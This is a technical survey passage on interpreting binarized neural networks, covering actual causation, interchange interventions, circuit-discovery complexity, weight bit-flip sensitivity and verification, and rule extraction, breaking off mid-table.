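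The second condition matters most when a network has a backup. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken even without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But Billy's rock did not hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays intact when Suzy doesn't throw. Her throw is therefore a cause, while Billy's is not.

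The hollyhock network has backups too. For the plant with all four features, flipping the active hidden unit off changes the answer to "no", whereas changing the stem colour switches on another unit in its place. Which features count as causes depends on whether the causal model contains the hidden units:

| Variables in the model | Actual causes of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Features and output only | foliage; leaves with flowers; leaves with stem |
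| Features, hidden units and output | foliage; leaves; flowers; stem |

In the larger model, holding the backup unit off means that changing any one feature changes the output. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure and regards the difference between the models as an advantage, because someone who includes variables for the mechanism presumably wants to know which mechanism operated. For a network, the two rows separately describe its function and its mechanism, which an explanation must distinguish.

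However, holding the backup unit off after changing the stem creates a run that no plant could produce. Halpern handles similar problems in some everyday examples by discounting situations that are less normal than what actually happened. For a network, reachability would be a stricter standard and easier to check. But applied to whole runs, it would rule out every intervention that overrides a hidden unit, and the extra causes in the second row would disappear.

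Backups also complicate experiments on language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier one. The total effect of disabling a part on the output can then differ greatly from the direct effect, which experimenters measure by keeping the later parts at their original values.

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single value is an actual cause is NP-complete. Each test takes only one run of the model, but there are exponentially many choices of which other variables to hold fixed. For a set of values, one must also show that no smaller set works, which adds a coNP-complete problem. Under earlier versions of the theory, deciding causation is harder by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, which also contains the Σ₂ᵖ problems of the previous section.

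### Tracing a changed decision

Chan and colleagues start by changing the input rather than flipping a hidden unit. Their Petri net of the exclusive-or network represents each multiplication, sum and sign operation as a separate event. A run is therefore an ordered list of events, and comparing two runs shows where they diverge.

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, +1) differ only in x₂ and produce outputs of −1 and +1. Changing x₂ from −1 to +1 raises the first hidden unit's sum from 0 to +2, which leaves its bit at +1. It lowers the sum of the second unit, h₂, from 0 to −2, which flips that bit to −1. The output unit's sum then rises from −2 to 0, which changes the prediction. The trace therefore attributes the change to h₂.

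This correctly explains how changing x₂ changed the output. Flipping h₁ at (−1, −1) would also have changed the output, but the trace misses this because changing x₂ did not flip h₁.

Chan and colleagues argue that neither a solver nor a list of activation values exposes this path, but in their example the list comes close. The hidden bits are (+1, +1) in one run and (+1, −1) in the other, so only h₂ changed. A solver's satisfying assignment also includes the hidden bits. The trace's advantage is that it shows the order of events and how they depend on each other, including a sum that changed without flipping its unit. In a larger network, where one input change flips hundreds of hidden bits, a trace alone wouldn't identify which of them were responsible for the output. Finding those bits would require setting some back and recomputing the output.

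Each solver check took less than 0.1 seconds, but the network has only four inputs. Chan and colleagues made the comparison by hand and have not yet proved that their translation is correct for every BNN. Their earlier software can automatically build large Petri nets for a different kind of logical model, the Tsetlin machine, so they expect the main obstacle to be searching the reachable states, whose number can grow much faster than the net.

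### Computing causes in practice

Programs can compute actual causes exactly, but so far they have been used to find causes among a network's inputs. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) covers ordinary ReLU networks with Boolean inputs and uses a separate set of equations to describe how the inputs depend on one another.

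In one example, a network classifies a loan applicant with high income, high expenses and negative cashflow as high risk. Switching expenses from high to low changes the classification, so high expenses are a cause. Changing only the cashflow does not, because the equations then give the applicant an unsecured loan exposure that keeps the risk high. But changing the cashflow while holding that exposure at its actual value, "none", does change the classification, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

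The program considers candidate causes in order of size. For each candidate, every other variable can either follow its equation or stay at its actual value. The program leaves many of these choices undecided and computes bounds on the network's output that cover every way of making them, so it doesn't have to try each combination separately. If all the outputs within the bounds agree with the original prediction, it discards that whole group of combinations, and if none do, it has found a cause. Otherwise it decides one more variable and computes the bounds again.

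With a limit of 180 seconds, the program found every actual cause in all test runs with up to 28 variables. Brute force reached 20 variables, with a median time of 92 seconds compared with 5.8 seconds for the program. More than two-thirds of the completed runs had several causes, so a tool that reports only one will often miss others.

Strobel and colleagues also examined a network that flags households receiving US food assistance for checks on benefit errors. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious. That percentage depends on their equations being correct, and people had to write those equations from the programme's regulations.

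Using hidden units as the variables would avoid this uncertainty, because the weights give their equations exactly, but there are too many of them. The program's worst case grows as 3ⁿ for n variables, and all of its runs with 34 variables timed out. Even small BNNs for digits have hundreds of hidden bits. The size of the ReLU network had little effect on running time, but only because its hidden units were not among the variables.

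Actual causes can also be used to test explanation tools. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) take tasks for which they can calculate the right answer and score each input by its degree of responsibility. If at least k other inputs must change before an input becomes decisive, its responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In "A or B", each input has responsibility 1/2 when both are true and 1 when both are false, since changing either one is then enough to change the output. The same measure would give each hidden bit in the state (−1, −1) a score of 1/2, whereas single flips would give both zero.

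When each variable appears only once in a formula, two passes are enough to calculate these scores. The first pass works upwards and finds the fewest changes that would reverse each part. The second works downwards and adds up the changes needed elsewhere. This shortcut doesn't work for most BNNs, because each hidden bit feeds many units in the next layer.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compared several tools with exact responsibility scores on randomly generated formulas. Across eight settings with non-monotonic formulas, their own tool, B-ReX, was 34% to 78% accurate on the most important inputs. Shapley values were 15% to 40% accurate, and multiplying each input by its gradient never exceeded 0.2%. The comparison favors B-ReX because they designed it to approximate responsibility. Shapley values divide credit by a different rule, so a low score here doesn't mean that a tool computed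 them badly. The gradient method's near-zero accuracy is harder to explain this way.

### Dividing credit among hidden units

Leblanc and Germain extend Shapley values from inputs to connections and hidden units. Their networks have one hidden layer of sign units and a linear output, which predicts a number rather than a class. The prediction is a weighted sum of the hidden bits, so an input's score splits into one part for each unit it feeds. Each part depends only on the inputs connected to that unit, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs per unit instead of the total number of inputs. Their training method allows at most two inputs per unit.

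Keeping the parts separate gives a score for each connection. The program adds the absolute values of the effects, so positive and negative effects don't cancel, and an input's total can be larger than its ordinary average SHAP score.

Leblanc and Germain score hidden units by treating the hidden bits as inputs to the linear output layer. Under the usual formula for linear models, a unit with output weight w that is +1 on a share p of the data has an average absolute score of 4|w|p(1 − p). This equals |w| when p = 0.5 and about 0.04|w| when p = 0.99. Flipping a unit, however, always changes the prediction by 2|w|, so a unit that almost never changes can be decisive for an unusual house even though it is unimportant across the dataset.

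The formula also treats the hidden units as independent. In the house-price network, three of the five units depend on the same income figure, so their scores shouldn't be read as the effects of three separate facts. The additive output makes this network unusually easy to analyze, because flipping a given unit has the same effect whatever the other units do, and overdetermination cannot arise. Neither property holds when another layer of sign units follows.

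### Copying hidden values from another run

Flipping a hidden unit tests whether it affects the output. Interchange interventions test what the unit represents by copying its value from a run on one input into a run on another. An explanation from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers and may store the sum of the first two in one hidden unit. That sum is 4 for the input (1, 3, 5) and 9 for (4, 5, 6). If the unit does store this sum, copying its value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) should change the output from 4 + 5 = 9 to 9 + 5 = 14.

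If the network and the proposed account agree on every such test, the account is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler model whose parts have the same effects as the corresponding parts of the network. The share of tests on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. A network can give the right output on every ordinary input and still score poorly if it computes those outputs differently from the account.

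The exclusive-or network is small enough to test two accounts completely. According to one, h₁ detects (+1, −1), h₂ detects (−1, +1), and the output is +1 if either detector is active. This account correctly predicts the result of every possible copy, including copies that produce the unreachable state (−1, −1).

The other account is that the network checks whether at least one input is +1 and whether they are not both +1, and outputs +1 if both checks succeed. This gives the right output for all four inputs. But suppose we run the network on (−1, −1) and copy in the result of the "at least one" check from (+1, +1). Both checks now succeed, so the account predicts +1. In the actual network, both hidden units are +1 for each of these inputs, so copying either or both changes nothing and the output stays at −1. The account is therefore false of this network, whichever hidden units are supposed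 to store the check.

Two-valued units make these tests simpler. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) intervenes on neurons in small language models by setting their activations to zero, to an average, to their values on a different prompt, or to their values on a chosen source prompt. For a ±1 unit, copying a value from another run either flips it or leaves it unchanged, so a single unit needs only one test per input. A group of g units has at most 2^g combinations to try.

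An engineer could also use a solver to check every pair of inputs instead of a sample. The engineer would encode the two original runs, the run with the copied bits, and the proposed account, then have the solver search for a pair of inputs on which the network and the account disagree. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the account correctly predicts the effect of copying those bits between any two inputs.

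Binary units don't help much with finding an account to test. The Stanford researchers note that a concept can occupy part of a layer or a set of units, which leaves an astronomical number of possible matches between an account and a network. They narrow these down with heuristics, or train the network from the start to pass the interchange tests for a chosen account. Copying a unit's value from one run into another can also produce a state that no input reaches. Copying h₁ from the run on (+1, −1) into the run on (−1, +1) gives (−1, −1) again, although both bits come from real runs.

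### How hard it is to find a circuit

In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network that accounts for some behavior. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, determined how hard it is to find several kinds of circuit in plain layered networks. In the table, k is a limit on the number of units, and "one input" means what they call the local version of each question.

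| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most k units reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can fixing at most k units at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying at most k units from another run produce that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
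| Do at most k units include a member of every circuit that suffices? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k units from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

These results also apply to shallow networks, since the problems remain hard when depth is fixed at a small number. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably find circuits close to the smallest size. Counting the circuits that suffice for one input is #P-complete.

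Those results concern networks in general, but binary units don't make the problem easier for hidden flips. The bits of a hidden layer are the inputs to the rest of the BNN, so some set of flips in that layer can change the prediction exactly when the remaining network gives a different answer for some setting of those bits. Deciding whether such a setting exists is as hard as SAT. The engineer can still reuse the solver encoding by dropping the earlier layers and letting the chosen hidden bits vary.

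Deleting units one at a time, in a single pass, may not leave a minimal circuit. A single pass is enough for the abductive explanation algorithm, which does the same with inputs. But removing one unit can break the output and removing another can restore it, just as flipping h₁ cancelled the effect of flipping h₂, so the remaining circuit may still contain units that could be removed, alone or together. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find a minimal circuit of any size for one input.

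Adolfi and colleagues do identify an easier goal. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known unit whose removal changes it, though it may also contain any number of unnecessary units. One can find such a circuit by deleting units one by one until the output changes, then restoring the last one. They suggest that popular circuit-finding programs, which also delete components one by one, often find circuits of this kind, which would explain why those programs can return unnecessary units.

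The gap between the columns may also explain why a circuit often reproduces a network's output on every example a researcher tries but fails on other inputs. Finding a circuit that suffices on its own for all inputs belongs to a harder complexity class than finding one for known inputs, so a method that does well on a test set may have no practical way to find one that works in general. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

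Exhaustive tests remain possible for small groups of units. To check whether 20 hidden units act as backups for one another, a researcher can remove or flip every combination of them on a given input in about a million runs. The same test on 60 units would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

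## Flipping stored weight bits to find which parameters matter

Flipping a stored weight bit affects one unit on every input, whereas flipping a hidden bit affects every unit in the next layer on a single input. The usual way to score a weight is to flip it, rerun the network on a dataset and record how far accuracy falls. This score measures the weight's overall importance but doesn't show what caused a particular decision.

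The exclusive-or network has six weights:

| Flipped weight | Inputs whose output changes | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | (−1, −1) and (+1, −1) | 50% |
| x₂ to h₁ | (+1, −1) and (+1, +1) | 50% |
| x₁ to h₂ | (−1, +1) and (+1, +1) | 50% |
| x₂ to h₂ | (−1, −1) and (−1, +1) | 50% |
| h₁ to output | all except (−1, +1) | 25% |
| h₂ to output | all except (+1, −1) | 25% |

By this measure the two output weights matter most. The other four tie, although each affects a different pair of inputs.

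Interpretability has no established method called "bit-flip attribution". Evidence about which stored bits matter comes from reliability and security research, which studies bit flips caused by radiation, low supply voltage and deliberate tampering. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) is a sensitivity analysis tool for networks on small devices. *BitFlipScope* (2025) comes closer to attribution, but it traces a language model's malfunction to a corrupted parameter rather than tracing a normal output to the parameters that produced it.

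### The expected error of a binary unit

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far a unit's weighted sum Σxᵢwᵢ, with weights of ±1, moves when each weight flips independently with probability p.

1. Flipping weight i replaces xᵢwᵢ with −xᵢwᵢ, which changes the sum by −2xᵢwᵢ.
2. Since each flip has probability p, the average change in the sum is −2pΣxᵢwᵢ.
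3. The variance of the change from weight i is 4p(1−p)xᵢ². The flips are independent, so the variances add up to 4p(1−p)‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs.
4. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the average change:

4p(1−p)‖x‖² + 4p²(Σxᵢwᵢ)²

For 100 inputs of ±1, p = 0.01 and a sum of 10, the first term is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 3.96 and the second is 4 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.04, so the expected squared error is 4. The root-mean-square error is therefore 2, the same size as the change from a single flip. At this rate, an average of one of the 100 weights flips.

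The error changes the output only if the sum crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 0, this requires at least six more flips that lower the sum than flips that raise it. The probability of that is about one in 80,000.

### Why the position of a bit matters in other formats

Flipping a binary weight always changes it by 2. In an integer with several bits, bit k is worth 2ᵏ, so the squared error from flipping it is proportional to 4ᵏ. When flips are rare, the leading bit of an 8-bit weight accounts for 75% of the expected squared error, the next bit for 19% and the remaining six for 6%. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments on six datasets, with 55.5% of the damage coming from the leading bit, 31.6% from the next and 12.8% from the other six. These shares are more even partly because the error measure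 is root-mean-square error, which is proportional to the size of a flip rather than its square.

Floating-point numbers are more fragile because some of their bits encode an exponent. Flipping the leading exponent bit of a 32-bit 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) found that an image generator's output depended more on which kind of bit flipped than on how often flips occurred. Even at high rates, flips in the lowest bits left the images fairly close to the originals, while flips in the sign or exponent ruined them.

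Flipping a binary weight always moves it across its whole range, whereas flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit weight moves it across half. If we scale both formats so that the largest weight is 1, and each bit flips with probability p, the expected squared error per weight is about 4p for binary weights and 1.3p for 8-bit weights. Binary weights have the smaller error only when we measure it relative to the size of a typical weight. If a typical 8-bit weight is a quarter of the largest, its expected squared error is about 21p times the square of its value, compared with 4p for a binary weight.

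### Comparing networks under random flips

Bacellar and colleagues tested small networks on tasks such as digit and spoken keyword recognition, with about 100 random trials per setting. Networks with 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point weights fell to chance accuracy when about one in 100,000 bits was flipped, while BNNs remained usable up to about one in 1,000.

They also tested lookup networks, in which each unit reads a few bits, uses them as an address in a stored table and outputs the bit at that address. A unit with six inputs has a 64-bit table, so flipping one table bit changes the unit's output for only one of 64 input patterns, whereas flipping a binary weight changes the unit's sum on every input. The lookup networks lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of their bits flipped and 8 points with 20%, while convolutional BNNs had already fallen to chance at 10%. The lookup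 networks also had fewer connections per unit and a different architecture, so the tables may not explain the whole difference.

Comparing networks of different sizes at the same flip rate can be misleading. With one flip per 100,000 bits, a floating-point digit-recognition network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 units was barely affected. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate in wide layers. But the larger network also stores 16 times as many bits, so it receives about 260 flips instead of 16. On average, about eight of those flips hit a leading exponent bit, compared with 0.5 in the smaller network, and a single such flip can do a lot of damage.

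Some binary networks tolerate far more flips than these BNNs. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the language model BERT with 1-bit weights in *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)*. One version, which also had 1-bit activations, classified the sentiment of sentences with 85% accuracy and lost only 3.7 points when 10% of its weight bits flipped. The same design lost 12 points with 8-bit activations. A second design with 8-bit activations fell from 91% to chance on a different task. Coarse activations round away small errors in a sum that finer activations would preserve.

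### How many flips a unit can absorb

*Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measures this absorption for individual units. Each weight flip moves a unit's sum by at most 2, so the sum's distance from the threshold determines how many flips are certain to leave the unit's output unchanged. The unit with a sum of 10 and a threshold of 0 keeps its output after any five flips. The paper's first metric is the share of units, averaged over a dataset, whose sums are at least a given distance from the threshold.

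Among BNNs trained on clothing images and CIFAR-10 with random weight flips, those trained with more flips had larger margins, and those with larger margins kept more of their accuracy under flips. But *MCEL* (2026) reports that an attempt to improve tolerance by optimizing the margin was unsuccessful. One possible reason is that the margin metric counts every unit equally, however little the unit affects the prediction.

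The second metric addresses this by flipping one hidden unit's output on every test image and recording the relative loss of accuracy. Buschjäger and colleagues expected that training with flips would spread importance more evenly. In a network with two layers of eight units, training with 5% flips reduced the variance of the importance scores from 0.013 to 0.004. With two layers of 128 units, the variance rose slightly but was tiny in both cases. Some units had negative scores, meaning that flipping them improved accuracy.

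### Which weights matter most

Flipping any binary weight changes it by the same amount, but some flips affect the network more than others. Gao and colleagues estimated each weight's importance by multiplying the size of a flip by the gradient of the loss, the network's measure of error. They then flipped 10% of all weight bits. Restoring the 5% of weights ranked most important returned the fully binary model almost to its original accuracy. Restoring a random 5% would only have lowered the flip rate from 10% to 9.5%, so the ranking identifies weights that matter.

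In the attention layers, which combine information from different words, the important weights were concentrated in a few heads, the parallel units that make up each layer. More than 70% of the important weights were in the feed-forward layers, but those layers contain two-thirds of all weights. Flips did the most damage in the first matrix of each feed-forward layer. More than two-thirds of that matrix's outputs are normally negative, and the next step sets these to zero. Flips change the signs of some outputs, which changes which ones are set to zero.

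In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) found an even more uneven distribution in an 8-bit image classifier. By the same kind of estimate, 1% of the weights accounted for 19.5% of the possible damage from flipping the leading bit. They checked the estimate by flipping bits. Among the 1,000 weights with the highest estimates, the worst 100 flips raised the loss by an average of 0.031 each, while flips of 1,000 random weights caused no measurable change.

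Retraining the network to be less sensitive to bit flips cut the number of weights above the original top-1% threshold from 112,000 to 13,000, while accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.9%. Most of the improvement came from shrinking the largest weights in each layer. Those weights set the scale of the layer's number format, so shrinking them means that each flip in the layer changes a weight's value by less. A weight's importance under flips therefore depends partly on how the network stores it.

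One of their experiments shows that gradient estimates can be misleading. When they strongly penalized only the estimated damage from flipping the most sensitive weights, the share of weights above the threshold fell from 1% to 0.35%, but the worst actual flips did as much harm as before.

### Proving that no single flip matters

Tests on a dataset can miss a harmful flip. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built BFAVerifier, which checks whether changing up to a given number of bits in any one parameter can alter a prediction, for every input in a region:

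1. For each parameter, the program finds a range that includes every value the flips could produce.
2. It runs bound propagation with this range. If the bounds rule out a different prediction, the parameter is safe.
3. If they don't, it splits the range into smaller parts and tries again.
4. It passes any parameters that remain to an exact solver, which either finds a harmful flip or proves that there is none.

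The problem is NP-complete, but handling many flips together made the bounding steps up to 30 times faster than checking each flip separately. Typically, nearly all parameters are safe, but a flip in one of the few others can still change the network's prediction. One set of 120 tests used small 8-bit digit classifiers, with each test covering one image and all single-bit flips. On average, between 99.2% and 99.9% of each network's parameters passed the bounding steps, but 69 of the tests still found a flip that changed the prediction.

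Networks for aircraft collision avoidance gave worse results. In 165 tests that allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in a parameter, the program proved the network safe in 14, found a harmful change in 133 and ran out of time in 18. All these tests changed one parameter at a time, so they don't rule out harm from flips in two different parameters.

The solver encoding of a BNN could support the same check. Each weight would become a variable, and a cardinality constraint would limit how many weights differ from their stored values. The limit could allow several weights to change at once, and the encoding would not need ranges because a binary weight has only one other value.

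### Parameters that stay at high precision

Quantized networks usually keep a few parameters, such as biases and normalization constants, at higher precision than the weights. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single random bits and measured the share of intermediate activations that changed by more than 10%. In the image classifier ResNet18, the medians were:

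| Location of the flip | Share of activations changed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision parameters | 0.54 | 75 points |
| Quantized weights | 0.01 | 0 points |

A bias affects every output of its channel, while a weight acts through only one of the channel's inputs. In seven of the eight networks tested, flips in high-precision parameters did more damage when they changed more activations. The few damaging flips in quantized weights were not reliably the ones that changed the most activations, so counting changed activations is a poor substitute for measuring the output.

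The uniform error formula covers only a BNN's binary weights, so the network's most sensitive bits may be in the parts that stay at high precision.

### What importance reveals about function

A weight with a low score can still matter. In the unit with a sum of 10, no single flip changes the output, so all 100 weights score zero on that input even though together they determine the result. Whole units that matter can also score low when the other units are enough to produce the same output. In Buschjäger and colleagues' networks with eight units per layer, the importance scores had a standard deviation of about 0.11. With 128 units per layer, it was about 0.002, so the scores barely distinguished one unit from another.

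Flipping weights in pairs would expose some of this redundancy, but the 36.8-million-weight MNIST network of Courbariaux and colleagues has about 7 × 10¹⁴ pairs, too many to test exhaustively. Combined flips can also cancel each other out. When Bacellar and colleagues flipped every bit in their lookup networks, the networks with an even number of layers recovered much of their accuracy.

A high score doesn't show that a parameter carries a concept. Flipping a bias can disrupt half of a network's activations, whatever they represent. Rahaman and Bhunia's retraining made thousands of weights less important, yet the network classified images almost as well as before. The heads that Gao and colleagues identified are reasonable places to look for important computations, but other experiments, such as copying the heads' values between runs, are needed to find out what they compute.

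Accuracy also doesn't show which inputs a parameter affects, as with the four tied weights of the exclusive-or network. Rahaman and Bhunia found a similar problem in classifiers with 100 or 1,000 classes. When they averaged the damage over all classes, weights that were crucial for one class ranked only modestly.

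## Extracting rules, and training networks that are logic from the start

Flipping a unit or a weight shows how much it matters, but not what it computes. In rule extraction, researchers try to describe what a trained network computes by rewriting it as if-then rules. They have worked on this for about 30 years, mostly with two kinds of methods. Decompositional methods find rules for individual units and combine them, whereas pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its predictions. Other researchers avoid extraction by training networks whose units are already small logical rules.

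### How many rules one unit needs

A binarized unit is already a rule, because it outputs +1 exactly when at least k of its n literals are true. Researchers in rule extraction call this an M-of-N rule. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) point out in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* that, conversely, every M-of-N rule is a threshold unit with binary weights.

Plain if-then rules are far less compact. A unit with 10 inputs that outputs +1 when at least 5 literals are true needs 252 rules, with 1,260 literals in total. Each set of five literals forms a rule ("if all five are true, output +1"). Every rule needs all five of its literals, because four true literals are not enough. Every rule is also necessary, because an input that makes only its five literals true satisfies no other rule. A unit with 20 inputs and a bound of 10 needs 184,756 rules.

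"At least 5 of these 10" is clearly the better explanation of such a unit, but it doesn't make a large network readable. In the MNIST network of Courbariaux and colleagues, each unit counts hundreds or thousands of literals, and after the first layer every literal is the result of another count.

### Shortening the rules

Odense and d'Avila Garcez looked for shorter M-of-N rules that only approximate a unit. They worked with continuous networks, so they first had to turn every value into a yes or a no:

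1. Choose a threshold for the unit, so that being above or below it reveals as much as possible about the network's predicted label.
2. Choose a threshold for each of its inputs, so that the resulting literal reveals as much as possible about whether the unit is on. Negate the literal if the input's weight is negative.
3. Sort the literals by the size of their weights. For every N, consider only the N literals with the largest weights, and try every value of M.
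4. Pick the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

The error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit give different outputs. Complexity is the logarithm of the number of literals in the equivalent plain rules, scaled so that the longest possible rule scores 1. Sorting reduces an exponential search to roughly n² candidates for n inputs. In a BNN, the first two steps would be unnecessary, but the third could not use weight size as a guide because all the weights have the same size.

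For one unit in a network trained on clothing images, the best rule under little penalty was 5-of-13. A mild penalty shortened the rule to 3-of-4 and raised the error by a factor of 1.7. A heavy penalty reduced it to a single input, with about five times the original error. Written as plain rules, 5-of-13 takes 1,287 conjunctions and 3-of-4 takes four.

The method worked best on the output layer:

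| Dataset | Complexity, no penalty | Agreement with the network | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| MNIST | 0.70 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing images | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

For the MNIST network, whose output units have 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.06 is about that of the rule "at least 4 of 8", and 0.70 corresponds to roughly 10²⁷ literals in plain rules. The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because a rule that always outputs "no" would agree with any one of the ten output units about 90% of the time.

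The hidden layers were much harder. The layer before the output had many inputs that barely mattered individually but together had a large effect, so no short rule fit well. Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that it may be impossible to use rule extraction as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. Each layer also received its true inputs from the network during these tests, whereas chaining the rules from input to output would let errors accumulate.

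Odense and d'Avila Garcez made one comparison that bears on whether discrete states allow simpler rules. Their two networks differed only in activation function, one using tanh and the other ReLU. For about the same minimum error, the rules for the first three layers could be much simpler in the tanh network. The researchers suspect this is because tanh outputs flatten out near −1 and +1, which leaves fewer inputs that matter only slightly. A sign activation is completely flat on either side of zero, but they didn't test one.

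They also replaced the MNIST network's output layer with the extracted rules and tested the result on 1,000 adversarial images, all of which the original network misclassified. The rules classified 376 correctly. This might be useful as a defense, but it is evidence against the rules' faithfulness, because they disagree with the network on at least 376 of those images despite agreeing on nearly all ordinary ones.

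### Rules for convolutional BNNs

In *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021) extracted rules from networks whose inputs and activations are binary but whose weights can be real numbers. They converted each image to black and white. Then a search program learned a rule for each convolutional filter from examples of its inputs and outputs. The filter and its rule both apply to one small patch at a time, moving across the image, so the rule's length depends on the size of the patch, not the size of the image. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a group, is a logical "or" when the values are bits.

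A rule for a 3 × 3 patch might be "pixel 6 is white and pixel 8 is black, or pixel 9 is white". One can draw each side of the "or" as a small picture, with the required pixels in white or black and the rest in grey. In later layers, the literals refer to the outputs of earlier filters, so the pictures are harder to interpret.

The user sets the maximum number of parts, which determines how closely the rule can fit. A filter that computes "at least 5 of 9" needs 126 parts for an exact match, so a readable rule must be approximate. Burkhardt and colleagues report that combining rules layer by layer matched the network better than fitting rules to it as a black box. They also argue against always preferring short rules. A short rule may use just enough pixels to separate two classes, while a longer one can describe what a typical member of a class looks like.

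### Checking extracted rules

A search program that learns from examples can return a rule that fails on other inputs. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied whether extracted rules hold for the network, whether they contradict one another, and whether they determine the output for every input. Most versions of these questions are coNP-complete for both Boolean and ReLU networks. For a BNN, a solver can check whether the rules hold.

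Accuracy is a poor substitute for this check. *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracts rules from five networks that use the Adult census dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The rules were 84.5% to 87.2% accurate on the people they covered, while the networks were 84.3% to 84.6% accurate on the whole test set. But rules can leave out the hard cases, so their accuracy should be compared with the networks' accuracy on the same people. Even equal accuracy would not show the rules are faithful, because the rules and the network could make different mistakes.

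### Limiting what a unit can compute

A network is easier to read if every unit has few inputs or can compute only simple functions. The main designs restrict their units in different ways:

| Network | Inputs per unit | What a unit can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BNN | often the whole previous layer | a count, "at least k of n" |
| Rule-set network | any number, though training favors few | "and" |
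| Truth-table network | at most 9 | many kinds of Boolean function |
| Sparse truth-table network | 2 to 6 in the main experiments | a weighted threshold |
| Logic gate network | 2 | any of the 16 two-input functions |

Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, trained rule-set networks. Each hidden unit is an "and" of some inputs, and the output is an "or" of some hidden units. To make a unit with real weights behave as an "and", they tie its bias to its weights:

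y = (sum of wᵢxᵢ) − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

The inputs are 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 only if y = 1. With weights of 0.7 on A, −0.4 on B and 0 on C, y is 0.7A − 0.4B + 0.3. This equals 1 only when A = 1 and B = 0, so the unit computes "A and not B". In general, for the unit to output 1, every input with a positive weight must be 1 and every input with a negative weight must be 0. An input with zero weight has no effect. A penalty during training pushes weights to exactly zero, which shortens the rules and removes some of them.

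On the Adult data, the rule sets were 83.0% accurate, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary six-layer network. They had only about six rules, but these averaged 13 or 14 conditions each. On a credit-risk dataset, rule sets with about two rules of six conditions each were 69.7% accurate, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary network. The rules are faithful to the network because, in this design, the network consists of those rules.

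### Truth tables with at most 512 rows

*Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) allows more complicated units. Each filter is a small network with real-valued weights and intermediate values, but it has at most nine input bits and one output bit. One can therefore run it on every possible input, at most 512 in total, and record the outputs in a truth table. The table describes the filter's function completely, so the internal weights are no longer needed.

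They use the Quine–McCluskey method to turn the table into a rule. In one example, the four input bits record whether a person went to university, is married, was born in the US and was born in the UK. The filter outputs 1 only when the input is 0001.

1. List the rows with output 1. Here there is only 0001.
2. Mark the rows that cannot occur. Nobody is born in both countries, so the outputs for 0011, 0111, 1011 and 1111 don't matter.
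3. Merge any two listed or marked rows that differ in one position, and write x in that position. Rows 0001 and 0011 become 00x1. The marked rows merge in pairs, and the pairs then merge into xx11.
4. Keep the smallest set of merged patterns that covers every row from step 1. The pattern 00x1 is enough.

The rule is "born in the UK, not married and did not go to university". Without the second step, it would also need "not born in the US".

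The final layer adds up votes. Each rule that is satisfied adds to or subtracts from a score, and the total determines the prediction. Benamira and colleagues trained a large version with real-valued votes and a small version in which most votes are zero and the rest have equal size. They compared both with a linear rule model, which also adds up weighted rules but doesn't use a neural network to learn them:

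| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rules | Total size of rules |
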